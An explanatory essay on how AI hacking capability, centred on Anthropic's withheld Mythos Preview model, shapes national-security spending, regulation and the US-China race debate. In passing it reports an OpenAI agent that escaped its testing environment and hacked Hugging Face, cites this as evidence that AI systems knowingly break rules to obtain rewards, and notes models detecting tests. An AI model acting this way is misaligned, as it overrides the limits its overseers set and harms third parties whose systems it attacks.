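# How AI cyber risk drives national security spending, regulation and rivalry between states

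## Why states treat AI hacking as a matter of national security

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have become good at breaking into computers. They can read a program's code, find a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker can use) and write an exploit (code that uses the flaw). Until recently, only a small number of specialists could do this at a high level. During 2026, finance ministries, central banks and intelligence agencies began to treat the spread of this skill as a danger to the state. Their alarm has fed arguments over public spending, the regulation of AI companies, and whether the United States and China are pushing each other to build AI faster than anyone can make it safe.

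### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer in San Francisco, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provided the technical detail the same day. One of its examples is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could place the start about two billion positions away from the real one, making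 the numbers wrap round so that two comparisons that should never both be true were both true. The system then tried to write to an empty address and crashed. The thousand runs that produced this finding and several dozen others cost under $20,000 in total.

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) emphasises Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join the pieces into a complete chain, which worried Anthropic more than its ability to find flaws. When asked to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way into a machine and had one by morning.

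Anthropic made these claims about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them. Software maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, so for many of the rest Anthropic published only cryptographic fingerprints, which would let it prove later what it had known in April. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over a simulated corporate network from start to finish in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending that network.

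Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair the most important systems before other developers produced a similar model, which it expected soon. It also lacked safeguards that it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs. On 6 October 2026, it announced that Glasswing members would move into a wider three-tier programme in which security professionals apply for less restricted access to its strongest models.

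Before Anthropic announced the model, it was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely, according to Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to make sure they were preparing, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement presents the limit on the model's release as the company's own decision and mentions only "ongoing discussions" with the government, so it is unclear how much say officials had.

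Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April. The following week, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank, where most participants had expected to discuss war in the Middle East. Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* quotes IMF head Kristalina Georgieva as saying, "We can't protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks."

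On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed a joint warning, which the NSA published as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed what industry was planning for and to change both attack and defence, and they wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They named no model or company and gave no date for public availability, but CyberScoop, in *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, took the warning to mean that models of the Mythos class would be available to the general public within the year.

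Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also raised the alarm in a letter to the G20 finance ministers on 28 August. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and ranked cyber risk from AI above every other item on the board's list. According to The Next Web's article *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, he cited a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

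### How hacking reaches the state

Governments tend to send concerns about AI's effect on jobs, or about biased decisions, to labour and consumer ministries, but they send hacking to the security services almost immediately, largely because of the systems it can reach. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws attention to operational technology, the computers that control physical processes in power grids, water treatment plants and factories. Much of this equipment is old, and its owners cannot easily switch it off to install a fix. In one survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations patched it at least monthly. IAPS also noted that Glasswing appeared to leave out the big manufacturers of such equipment, including Siemens and Rockwell, so the head start may not cover the systems whose failure a government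 would fear most. Mythos Preview at first failed the British institute's simulation of an industrial plant, but *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it.

Banks are exposed in a similar way. In a warning covered by Computer Weekly, the IMF said that finance shares "digital foundations" with energy, telecommunications and public services, and that one flaw in a shared component can expose several sectors to attack at once. Armed forces also depend on networks and on much of the same commercial software.

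Hacking also goes on in peacetime. In 2007, after Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial, a wave of digital attacks hit Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers. Commentators called it the first war in cyberspace, though Estonia was not at war. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude against roughly 30 targets around the world, and according to Anthropic, the AI handled 80 to 90% of the operation. Governments treat hacking as a security matter even in peacetime because most of it happens outside open conflict.

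It is also hard to know who carried out an attack. Attackers route their traffic through machines in third countries, hire criminals and copy one another's tools. Estonian ministers blamed Russia for the 2007 attacks, and Moscow denied it. Because a rival state might be behind any intrusion, security services examine cases that would otherwise be left to the police. AI probably makes this worse. The scale of an operation used to be a clue, since only states could afford the staff, but IAPS describes a lone attacker who in early 2026 reportedly used AI to break into nine Mexican government organisations and take hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. In the Chinese case, Anthropic could expose the campaign because it operated the model. When an attacker runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone can run it) on private machines,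 no AI company can observe its use.

The last reason is that the same skill serves defence, espionage and attack. Defenders, spies and saboteurs all look for flaws, whether to fix them, to read information secretly or to break something. IAPS describes a Chinese system that channels newly discovered flaws to the state, which reports them to developers or keeps them for its own operations. Western governments also combine defence and espionage in the same agencies. Five of the six people who signed the Five Eyes warning lead the defensive arms of agencies that also collect foreign intelligence.

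Unlike earlier hacking tools, an AI model may have hacking skills that are hard to separate from its other abilities. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic never specifically trained Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which made the model better at both repairing software and attacking it. If that is right, a government cannot easily restrict the hacking skill without restricting the rest of the model. Concern about hacking then becomes concern about frontier AI in general, and about which country has the most capable models.

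### Security framing

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how an issue becomes a matter of security. The book is the main text of what became known as the Copenhagen School, and its term for this process is securitization, or, more plainly, "security framing". Someone with authority presents a thing that people value, usually the state or the nation, as facing a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and officials can move faster, spend more and break rules that they would otherwise have to obey. Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009), in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, quote the test from the 1998 book: the threat must have "a saliency sufficient to have substantial political effects". Politicians can frame both real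 and imaginary dangers in this way.

Buzan and his co-authors dismissed the Pentagon's attempt to frame hacking as a threat to critical infrastructure, judging that the attempt had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Eleven years later Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that this judgement was out of date. They pointed to a presidential commission on infrastructure, a place for cyber security inside the US Department of Homeland Security, a national strategy in 2003 and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre in Estonia in 2008. Cyber security therefore already had agencies, budgets and a habit of describing threats as catastrophes when the alarm over Mythos began.

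Two of the patterns that Hansen and Nissenbaum identified fit 2026 well. "Hypersecuritization" is their word for scenarios of sudden, large-scale disaster that spreads from one system to the next. Bailey's remark in April that Mythos Preview might "crack the whole cyber risk world open" is an example. "Technification" means presenting an issue as one that only experts can judge, which takes it out of political debate. The ministers who met in Washington that month could not test the model themselves, and most of the evidence consisted of flaws that Anthropic could not yet responsibly describe.

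Not every official warning is security framing in the full sense. The Five Eyes agencies wrote mostly about business risk and the duties of company boards. Their advice was urgent but stayed within normal politics. They asked for faster patching, fewer systems exposed to the internet and rehearsed plans for a breach, and admitted that none of this was new. Hassett's account of an informal understanding that kept a commercial product off the market is closer to the exceptional measures described in the theory. Anthropic's announcement is also closer, because in it the company treats insecure software as part of a contest between states, arguing from the model's hacking ability that the United States and its allies need to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

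### The security dilemma, and its cyber version

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation of why one state's defensive measures trouble another in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and those states respond in kind. This can happen even if no state wants a conflict, because each government cannot be sure what the others intend, now or after a change of leadership.

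Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with the technology available, and on whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A country that builds fortresses, for example, frightens its neighbours less than one that builds tanks. The dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage and states can't tell whether others are preparing to attack or defend.

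Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that computer networks come uncomfortably close to that worst case. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A state wants to know what its rival's hackers are planning. The best place to find out is inside the rival's networks, so it breaks in, for what it regards as defensive reasons.
2. A serious cyberattack takes long preparation. States that want the option of attacking in a crisis therefore have to gain access well beforehand, in peacetime.
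3. The rival discovers the intruder. At this stage espionage and preparation for attack look much the same, since both begin with hidden access, and an intruder who came to read files can often use the same foothold later to destroy them.
4. The rival cannot afford to assume the best. It prepares for an attack, and part of that preparation is to break into the first state's networks.
5. The first state finds those intrusions and takes them as proof that it was right to worry.

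Models like Mythos Preview change some of these steps, which could lower some risks and raise others. IAPS expects that states with enough computing power could train systems to find flaws in a target's software on demand, and that more autonomous agents could let them launch operations without months of preparation. A state that can break in when it needs to has less reason to infiltrate a rival's networks years ahead, which would remove some of the provocation. But the rival would also lose the warning it used to get from slow preparation, and may feel it has to act on weaker evidence.

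The dilemma also applies to the models themselves. Glasswing is a programme for repairing software, but Beijing could just as accurately see it as a group of American organisations with early access to a model that can break software used all over the world. The company that built it has also discussed the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with the US government.

### From capability to danger

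Put together, these ideas suggest a way in which the fear of AI hacking could make AI itself more dangerous. It is a chain of five claims:

1. Capability: frontier models make hacking much cheaper or more powerful.
2. Alarm: officials conclude that the security of the state is at stake.
3. Money and rules: governments spend more on AI and cyber defence, and make rules about who may build, buy or use advanced models.
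4. Rival's response: other states see these steps as a threat and take similar ones.
5. Faster or less careful development: under the pressure of that competition, developers build or release more capable AI before the means to secure it and keep it under human control are adequate.

Any of these can fail even if the earlier ones hold, and a policy that followed the Mythos announcement was not necessarily caused by it. A budget or trade restriction that appeared after April 2026 may have been in preparation for years. For example, the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the announcement, and the two were fighting over the label in court that same week, so the US government's later treatment of the company was not necessarily a reaction to the model. Government actions in the autumn are also harder to attribute to Mythos, because by then the Hugging Face incident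 had given officials another reason for fear.

Those who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead accept that AI has these hacking abilities and think the alarm is justified. But they think China would pursue the same abilities whatever Washington did, so they reject the idea that Western spending and controls drive China's response. They also think a lead gives the West time to be careful. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and it recommended keeping export controls, the legal limits on giving foreign countries advanced chips, to preserve that lead.

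Those who want states to stop racing think all five claims may well describe where things are heading, but they dispute that alarm has to produce competing national programmes. In their view, frightened governments could also agree on limits that bind all of them, and choices about spending and regulation can still keep alarm from leading to rivalry.

Sceptics dispute the first step in the national security argument. They doubt that the capability is as new as Anthropic suggested, or that it justifies the alarm, and some evidence supports them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public record, found a clear jump in writing exploits but a much less certain one in finding flaws, where earlier models were already strong and Glasswing had brought a surge of spending on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of internet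 software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch still concluded that the abilities were more than hype. Many sceptics also doubt that China is racing in the way Washington supposes. If they are right, the argument fails at the step where a rival responds, however well the models can hack.

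## The case for staying ahead of rivals

People who want the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI see AI hacking as a reason to build faster. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will get AI systems that can hack at this level whatever the leader does.
2. Whoever has such systems first can repair its own software before an attack comes, and can deter attackers by being able to hit back.
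3. A leader that slows down alone hands those advantages to a rival.
4. The leader should therefore keep its lead, and widen it if it can.

The first premise is well supported, at least over the long run. Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in coding and reasoning. If so, any country whose developers keep improving general models should eventually get the ability, even if nobody there sets out to build a model for hacking.

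Project Glasswing is based on the repair half of the second premise. Attackers and owners can use the same search for flaws, so it matters who runs it first. Google made a similar argument in a blog post before Mythos. It wrote that attackers had not yet used AI to develop new kinds of attack, so defenders were "still ahead — for now", but that America's advantage in AI "may not last". It asked for trade and export policies that help American firms build data centres, faster government buying of AI and cloud services, and closer cooperation on cyber defence. Google sells AI and cloud services, so it would profit from much of this.

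Deterrence is the weaker half of the case for staying ahead. A state that cannot identify its attacker doesn't know whom to threaten. It also cannot easily demonstrate a cyberweapon, because a rival that learns which flaw the weapon exploits can fix it.

Supporters of the third premise held it before Mythos gave them a vivid new example. In April 2023, after the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter on pausing advanced AI, a senator asked three witnesses at a Senate cybersecurity hearing about the idea. They said a pause was neither feasible nor militarily advisable, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause*.

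### Few rules and maximum speed

The argument comes in two versions, which recommend quite different policies. Vice President JD Vance set out the first at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, fourteen months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He argued that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. He promised that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. His best-known line was that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He went on to say that it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025).

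Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, gave the commercial side of this view that September. He said winning meant market share, with the world running on American chips and models. He defended letting Nvidia and AMD sell older chips to China, arguing that this helped American firms hold their share against rivals such as Huawei. He also used the race to argue against regulation by US states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), he told his audience, "We are in a race with China", and gave this as one reason the administration did not want California to set the rules.

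Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, makes the case on security grounds. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and markets regulator with no background in the technology industry. Since October 2026 he has also led the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks also reported in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries." He said being first would leave the government better able to deal with those risks.

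*Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) describes a television interview on 16 October in which Clayton gave more detail. He said that cyber risk is not new but AI "amplifies" it, and that the infrastructure at stake ranges from water and electricity to national defence. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have "significant technical capability", he said, and "We need to stay ahead of them." He said the government was also working on hardening the systems at risk. His remarks don't show how much of the hardening depends on having the world's best model. For example, a water company with old control equipment needs money and engineers to replace it, whichever country is ahead in AI.

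Clayton opposes a pause because other countries would carry on. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said in September, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He also thinks that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, the Justice Department and other agencies can already deal with the harms AI causes. His model is aviation. "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison supports him less than he suggests, because under the Air Commerce Act of 1926 the federal government had to encourage flying but also certify aircraft and license pilots, which goes well beyond liability law.

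David Sacks, the White House AI czar until March 2026 and still an adviser to Trump, is usually placed in this camp too, though his position has become more complicated. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Sacks answered "go ahead" in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so if their unreleased models are frightening, they can slow down without anyone's permission. He thought they also had a selfish reason to do so, since they would be liable if their products enabled a really damaging cyberattack. He objected to what he saw as the conditions attached to the slowdown: relief from antitrust law, a government approval process, and outside evaluators policing competitors who are not even at the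 frontier. Sacks therefore opposes rules much more than he opposes caution, and he probably doesn't think every month of the lead is vital to national security.

### A lead that buys time for safety

The second version treats the lead as something to spend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on a safety team at OpenAI, gave its fullest statement in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. His argument goes roughly like this:

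1. By about 2027, AI systems could plausibly do the work of AI researchers. A company could then run a huge number of copies at once and fit a decade of progress into a year or less.
2. The result would be superintelligence, in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability, and it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner thought that superhuman hacking might be enough by itself to disable an enemy's forces.
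3. That year would also be the most dangerous one, because people would have to keep control of systems that were changing faster than anyone could study them.
4. If a rival is only a few months behind, the leader can't afford to stop when something looks wrong. If the rival is much further behind, the leader can use part of the gap for safety work and still get there first.

Aschenbrenner also expected a clear lead to make an agreement easier. Once Beijing saw that it was going to lose, Washington could offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. Those who want to stop racing would instead negotiate now.

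Amodei's version of the argument centres on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips, and that export controls would largely determine whether China could get them. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that keeping chips from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

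His co-founder Jack Clark made the same case to Congress in June 2025. He said America could win the race, but "We have to get safety right." He asked for tighter controls on chips going to China, more government capacity to test models for security problems, and faster adoption of AI by the intelligence agencies. Stopping the spread of powerful AI "all runs through compute", or computing power, he said, according to IT Brew's *Anthropic co-founder makes case for proliferation of AI systems* (2025). Clark also admitted that China had one advantage, telling Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) that it was building "tons of nuclear plants" to power its data centres.

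This version also calls for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026, after Mythos, Amodei asked for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers including cyberattacks and loss of human control. Qualified third parties would do the testing, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. The Decoder noted that his example was the Federal Aviation Administration, because aircraft have to pass technical inspections before they go into service. Clayton also appeals to aviation, but he and Amodei draw opposite conclusions about whether an inspector should be able to block a product.

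The two camps also disagree about selling chips to China. For those who define winning as market share, selling older chips can make sense because it keeps customers away from Huawei. Those who define it as a lead in time object that every chip sold to China shortens the lead. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia earns more if it can export, and its chief executive advises the president on AI. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that export controls hold back.

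### The call for a "Manhattan Project-like program"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security side of trade with China, went furthest in turning this argument into a plan. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as humans at every mental task. The Commission wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies the highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

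Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also worry about China. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told Congress in April 2025 that if China reached superintelligence first, it would change the balance of power in unpredictable ways. Yet a month earlier he and two co-authors had attacked the Commission's plan because it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", as quoted in Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). They thought a rival would sooner sabotage the project, by cyberattack or other means, and that the fear of sabotage could keep every country from attempting one. Experts at the research institute RAND doubted this. AI work can be spread across many data centres, so there may be no single site to knock out, and a rival would struggle to know how far the project had got. These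 doubts suggest that sabotage is a less reliable check on a racing program, but not that rivals would do nothing.

Congress does not appear to have created the program, but the phrase "Manhattan Project" remained in use in the executive branch. By March 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race the "new Manhattan Project". In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order setting up the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter, welcomed it as the start of a national push for superintelligence. The passages it quotes from the order describe a more modest project, in which the Energy Department, national laboratories, universities and AI companies build a shared platform for using AI in science. Those passages refer to a race for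 technological dominance, but they don't set a goal of reaching AGI first or mention the Commission. Both the recommendation and the order came before Mythos, so the 2026 cyber alarm prompted neither.

### Theft and copying

A lead in AI gives a state little advantage if its rivals can copy the technology. A spy might copy a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, or learn the methods behind it through conversation. A competitor can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. Sometimes a foreign intelligence service can simply use a rival's model without stealing it. Frudd cites an Anthropic report that found Iran using the company's models to track US Navy ships, and a Chinese-linked operation using Claude to try to recruit spies.

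Officials take the danger of AI theft seriously. Vance said in Paris that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies, and promised that the administration would "block such efforts full stop", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. The charge is unproven, and Asianet Newsable notes that Clayton did not claim a state was behind it. Clayton said the case showed why winning the race was "a national security prerogative", but it could equally show that developing AI faster is pointless if companies fail to secure it.

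Aschenbrenner would have agreed with much of that. He thought security at the AI companies was so poor that they were on course to give China their most important methods. His worst case was the theft of a model just as it became able to do AI research. A rival far behind would then catch up overnight, and the time set aside for safety would be lost. He wanted the companies to secure their secrets immediately, with government help.

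The usual reply to the problem of theft is Clark's point about compute. A rival that steals a model's weights can't serve the model to millions of users or train its successor without enough advanced chips.

This reply works better for AI in general than for hacking. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so an intelligence service that stole a similar model could do a lot of damage with fairly few chips. Export controls can protect a country's lead in training the next model much better than its lead in hacking.

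Supporters can answer that a short lead is enough for repair, because defenders only need to find and fix the flaws before the other side has a similar model. IAPS put the gap with China at about seven months. That may be plenty of time for a browser, which can update itself within days. But many industrial operators rarely patch their systems, so seven months may pass before much of the repair work has begun at power stations and water plants.

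### Whether anyone spends the lead

The second version also depends on somebody using the time. Glasswing is the best evidence that somebody might, since Anthropic used its lead to give defenders a head start. This is close to what Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe, although Anthropic delayed a release while it kept developing better models.

In September Altman also accepted that development should go more slowly than it could, because safety checks and monitoring are expensive, but he added, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Trump instead saw the American lead over China as a reason to reject any significant slowdown, arguing that the country could not risk giving it up.

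Trump's answer shows a weakness in the argument that a lead gives a country time to slow down. If being ahead is a reason not to slow down, and being level or behind is an even stronger one, the country will never use its lead for that purpose. A serious plan would have to specify in advance how large a lead is enough and what would trigger a pause. Aschenbrenner gave a rough sense of the scale, but neither Trump nor Clayton has given a figure.

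The United States' seven-month lead over China does not give Anthropic the same lead over OpenAI, and a company that pauses may lose its customers to a competitor. Amodei wants the government to test every frontier developer, so that none of them gains by skipping safety work. Sacks thinks a duopoly can manage without this, and that customers already pay for reliable models. The investor Michael Burry suspects that incumbents simply want to slow their competitors down. Amodei's remedy fits the problem better, since each company fears that the other will not wait. But it needs a government willing to pass the rules, and the people now in charge of the policy prefer a different approach.

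Supporters of staying ahead can reply that they never promised a pause. Clayton thinks being first itself makes the country safer, and that safety work should go on alongside development. "We have to lead and lead responsibly," he said after the task force's first meeting. This position avoids the problem of deciding when to use the lead to slow down, but it gives up the claim that the lead provides extra time. It depends instead on the claim that American companies can make their systems safe while developing them at full speed.

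### If the rival is not racing

The first premise could still hold for hacking even if, as sceptics say, China is not sprinting towards superintelligence in the way that Washington imagines. A country with good general models will probably get good hacking models without racing anyone, and Clayton also lists adversaries other than China. Supporters also point to what China already does. The head of the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, argues in FedScoop's *The next 24 months in AI could shape the next 100 years* that Beijing has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. He also cites Volt Typhoon, a campaign in which Chinese hackers placed malware in American military and civilian infrastructure.

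Volt Typhoon is good evidence that China would use better hacking tools if it had them, but it is weak evidence of how soon China will have them, and the case for speed depends on that timing. If Chinese developers were advancing the frontier by themselves, they would reach the next level of capability at about the same time whatever American companies did, and an American slowdown would give them the lead. But if they advance partly by copying American models and methods, an American slowdown would slow them too. The United States could then take more time and lose less of its lead than the third premise assumes. This is a particular problem for people who stress how much China steals and distils, because the more China relies on copying, the less it could do alone.

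Supporters reasonably answer that nobody in Washington can be sure whether China is racing. China might be following today and racing next year, and Jervis's point about the security dilemma was that governments have to plan for intentions that can change. On this view, racing against a country that wasn't racing would waste money, but holding back against one that was could be far worse. This favours speed only if racing itself does little harm, which opponents of racing deny.

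## The case that racing makes every state less safe

Opponents of racing think that a race for the most powerful AI would do great harm and that even the winner would suffer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race between the United States and China could end badly: the leading country could lose, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI it had built.

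### Losing, fighting and losing control

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that talk in Washington of a race could push Beijing into a contest it has not clearly joined, which would help create the competitor the United States fears.

Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, which could lead to war. A government with only minutes to act may want software to decide for it, even about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. Several countries have given assurances that humans will stay in charge, but a weaker state that was losing ground might still find automation attractive.

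AI also makes it harder to tell which country is stronger. Governments can count planes and missiles, but tests of AI capability are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about the balance of power. Hacking adds to the confusion, because if one country has secretly broken into the other's military systems, both may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

The most serious fear is that AI could make a state's nuclear deterrent useless, for example by finding its submarines and mobile launchers or by making missile defence reliable. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Even if he is right, a government that believed its deterrent was about to fail might be quick to fire in a crisis.

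Rendall and colleagues are cautious about the likelihood of a preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival to stop it from growing too strong. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of such a war would rise if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already disputed.

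Loss of control is the risk that earlier arms races did not have. It comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Training rewards a system's behaviour but reveals little about the goals behind it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. Frontier models can also often detect tests, which makes good results less reassuring. Rendall and colleagues cite the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence that current systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. Experts disagree about how far such problems will grow. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

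Racing makes powerful AI more dangerous because developers can build it faster if they don't make it safe. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, so outsiders have less chance to object and rivals have less chance to work on safety together. And if several developers could each build a dangerous system, the least cautious of them decides how much risk everyone faces.

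Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that the United States could then frighten China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. He also assumed that the United States would want safety rules, but they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned.

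### Why the prize defeats the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the beliefs that would justify a race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They think a country that acted on these beliefs would have to get past three obstacles, each of which could destroy what it was trying to protect.

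The first obstacle is the rival's reaction. If Washington is about to gain the power to disarm China, Beijing has every reason to stop it beforehand. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways round this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no race to win.
- The United States might hide the project. But a project of this size would show in its electricity use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
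- China might think it could win. But then the race is close, and the lead that was supposed to buy time for safety does not exist.

Espionage makes the problem harder. If Chinese spies can steal American AI work, China keeps up easily and the American lead disappears. If American security stops them, China loses its easiest way of keeping up and has more reason to attack.

The second obstacle is keeping control of the AI itself. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman also argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely quickly, because rivals could keep up with slow progress. But very fast progress would leave the least time to work out how to control the result. They argue that loss of control is more likely, and would do more harm, if the advantage is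 as large as the racing states believe, but they take no position on how likely it is overall.

Even a state that overcame both problems would face a third at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over the country's own citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Americans who want to race to protect democracy from China could therefore lose it to a coup at home.

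This argument is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner and to the congressional commission that asked for a new Manhattan Project, but a much weaker one to Krishnan, who wants American firms to have the largest market share, or to an official who wants a good model for finding flaws in American software. Neither goal requires a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

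A supporter of racing could reply that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, would agree, but they think this weakens the case for racing because the reward shrinks while the dangers remain. That leaves a middle case in which the lead is valuable but not decisive and progress is fast but not explosive. Most current arguments about AI hacking concern this case.

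### Giving up rules for speed

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, deals with this middle case more directly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety rule that would cause a month's delay. He thinks this belief depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects.

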